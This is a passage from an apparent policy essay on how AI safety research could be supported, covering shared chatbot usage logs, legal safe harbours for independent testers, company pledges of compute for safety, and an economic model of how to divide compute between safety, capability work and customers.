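where *ε* is a privacy setting and each person can change the count by at most one. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy and more noise. If *ε* is 0.1, the average error is 10. That is small enough to tell whether a chatbot encourages 50 people a day to do something dangerous or 5,000, which outside tests could not do. But a count of 12 people in one town would be nearly useless, so harm to small groups would be hard to find.

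Limited samples can miss rare harms. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves a dangerous plan and the chatbot encourages 5% of those plans. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about one dangerous plan and most likely no harmful reply. Academics would need counts that cover every conversation, or samples picked by subject. Someone would also have to check the software that sorts the conversations, since a company could make a problem look rare by defining it narrowly.

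Companies worry about liability too, so Strauss and colleagues want legal protection for those that share their logs. They compare their scheme to US banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from being sued over honest reports. The comparison supports sharing logs with regulators better than sharing them with academics, because banks send their reports to a government office and must keep them secret. The law protects only the act of reporting, so a bank that launders money is still liable for it. AI companies should get the same limited protection, because a broader one would let them escape liability for harm by disclosing it.

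A duty to share might lead companies to collect less data, as Meta's lawyers allegedly advised its researchers to do. The rules would therefore have to specify what companies must record. Strauss and colleagues expect this to take little technical work, because standard software for logging AI systems already exists. They are probably right, but the legal work would be harder, especially where a hospital or bank has built a product on a company's model and promised its customers confidentiality.

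Some laws already cover parts of the scheme. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers have been able since October 2025 to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. Lawmakers designed that right with social media and search in mind, so it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot qualifies as one of those services. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help. The 2025 California law that planned CalCompute also requires large developers to report serious safety incidents confidentially to a state agency. Governments have so far done more to get information for themselves than for academics, and none of these three laws gives academics a general right to study a chatbot's usage records.

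### Protection for independent testers

To find out whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, researchers outside the company have to ask it for that help, which usually breaks the company's terms of use. The company may close their accounts or threaten to sue.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research that follows established rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend the accounts of genuine researchers. They suggested that companies let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies, because a company that made this decision itself could turn away critics it dislikes.

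A company's promise not to close researchers' accounts matters as much as its promise not to sue them. In 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI safety testing from a law against breaking digital locks, partly because researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own services. The exemption would not have restored an account that a company had closed.

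Attackers could pose as researchers, so companies would still need to limit what testers can do and investigate suspicious behaviour. Companies could also easily withdraw a voluntary safe harbour. But a safe harbour costs far less than supplying usage data, and it addresses a simple cause of neglect, researchers' fear of being banned or sued for their work.

### Promises to spend a fixed share

Even with grants and access, outsiders would have far fewer chips than the companies. Some reformers therefore want the companies themselves to spend more on safety.

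In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI much smarter than people, over four years. It set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

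The promise was also weaker than it sounded because it applied to the chips OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and AI companies' computing power was growing quickly. If a company's total doubled every year, an amount equal to 20% at the start would be 10% after one year and 1.25% after four. OpenAI did not explain how it would divide the amount among the four years, so an auditor would have struggled to tell whether the company was on schedule. Some of the computing that other OpenAI teams used for safety research may also count toward the promised amount.

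In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their proposal is larger than OpenAI's promise and grows with the budget, but it covers a wider range of work and is measured in money instead of chips.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the US government might eventually require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. A less strict proposal from IFP, a US think tank, would apply only after automated AI research passed a set level of danger. It would then give companies incentives to move resources from the dangerous work to safety, or to new uses for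 existing AI.

| Figure | Share for safety | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 promise | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, spread over four years |
| Bengio and colleagues' proposal | At least 33% | AI research budgets |
| AI Futures Project's proposal | 25% | All of a company's compute |
| Anthropic's estimate of its own use | About 6% | Research compute in one week of 2026 |

Anthropic's 6% would be a smaller share of its total compute, because it also uses chips to serve customers. The gap with the AI Futures Project's 25% is therefore wider than it appears in the table.

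Six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to let independent auditors assess their controls, but they did not set an amount of compute for safety research.

### Who would give up the chips?

A company that uses more compute for safety has to take it from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capability research.

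The model starts with a company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. Its AI can already do all of a programmer's work. At full speed, the AI takes 18 months to surpass the best human experts in nearly everything, while the company's compute doubles every six months. More capable AI is more dangerous, and Gan assumes a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it during those months. This number and several others are judgements rather than measurements, taken from an example by the AI Futures Project.

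Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the starting share would happen without any dedicated compute, for example from watching models in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns. With a safety share of *s* percent, the speed of learning compared with the starting speed is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5}}$$

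Raising the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it from 5% to 15% speeds up learning by a little over a third.

A regulator then looks for the split that reduces the danger most. The split must not delay any stage of AI progress by more than a year or reduce the value customers receive during the 18 months by more than 11.5%. Taking chips from customers reduces their service immediately, and taking chips from capability research also hurts them because better models arrive later.

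| Rule | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | None |
| Customers give up chips | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | None |
| Customers give up chips, but only early on | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% | None |
| Research gives up chips | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |

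Timing makes a large difference because knowledge gained early protects against all later danger and because customers lose less when chips are few and models are weaker. More frequent adjustments lower the chance of catastrophe to 51%.

The better source depends on whether customers can use the company's chips immediately after the 18 months, when capability research no longer needs them. If they can, they lose a lot from each month of delay, and Gan finds that the compute should come from customers. If they can't, delay does much less harm and some of the compute should come from capability research too, as the last row of the table shows. In both cases, capability research becomes the better source if it starts with more than about 64% of the company's compute.

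Anthropic may already be past that point. Its accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that Anthropic should pay for extra safety by slowing capability research. But the 73% includes compute for free users and for the company's internal use of its models, so the research share could be below 64%.

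The model is better for understanding these trade-offs than for predicting risk, because its results depend on its assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, early spending on safety cuts it to about 14%. In another version, where the danger continues after the 18 months, a fixed rule paid for by customers leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The model also includes only one company and represents its rivals only through a one-year limit on delay.

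### Telling safety work from capability work

A spending rule works only if someone can recognise safety research. Outsiders may be able to tell whether chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions, but training on human feedback uses the same chips whether the aim is to make a chatbot safer or more popular.

An auditor could reasonably count one of the Alignment Project's own grants as safety research, capability research or half of each. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. They hope to make the result of training easier to predict, so that developers can steer it towards safer models. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance.

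Companies don't keep the records an auditor would need. Anthropic plans the use of its chips as a single pool, not task by task. Its 6% estimate relies on staff labelling their work as best they could for one week. If a law required 25%, the easiest way to comply would be to relabel existing work as safety research.

These mistakes would matter in Gan's model. When safety work has no effect on capability, a regulator can fix the shares in advance and do almost as well as one who knows exactly how productive safety research is. But when safety work also speeds up capability, the fixed rule can leave the chance of catastrophe about six percentage points higher than it would be under a fully informed regulator.

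The AI Futures Project would avoid the problem by checking whether the work is public instead of whether it is safe. Companies would have to publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety compute. A company that secretly used these chips to improve its models would pay the full cost but share the benefit with every rival. The rule would thus use the market failure that Nelson and Arrow described to discourage capability research.

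If companies had to publish their safety experiments, they would avoid using their newest methods in them, so the research might not apply to their best models. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and would have auditors check the full records. Instructions for defeating safeguards would also need an exemption. The project would start at about 5% of compute, so that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capability.

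A spending rule could still produce the wrong mix of research. A company could meet the 25% requirement with work on human feedback and ignore the safety of interacting AI systems. The AI Futures Project would also let companies meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety non-profits. If many companies did so, people without a product to sell would choose more of the research questions, though their non-profits would depend on the companies for compute.
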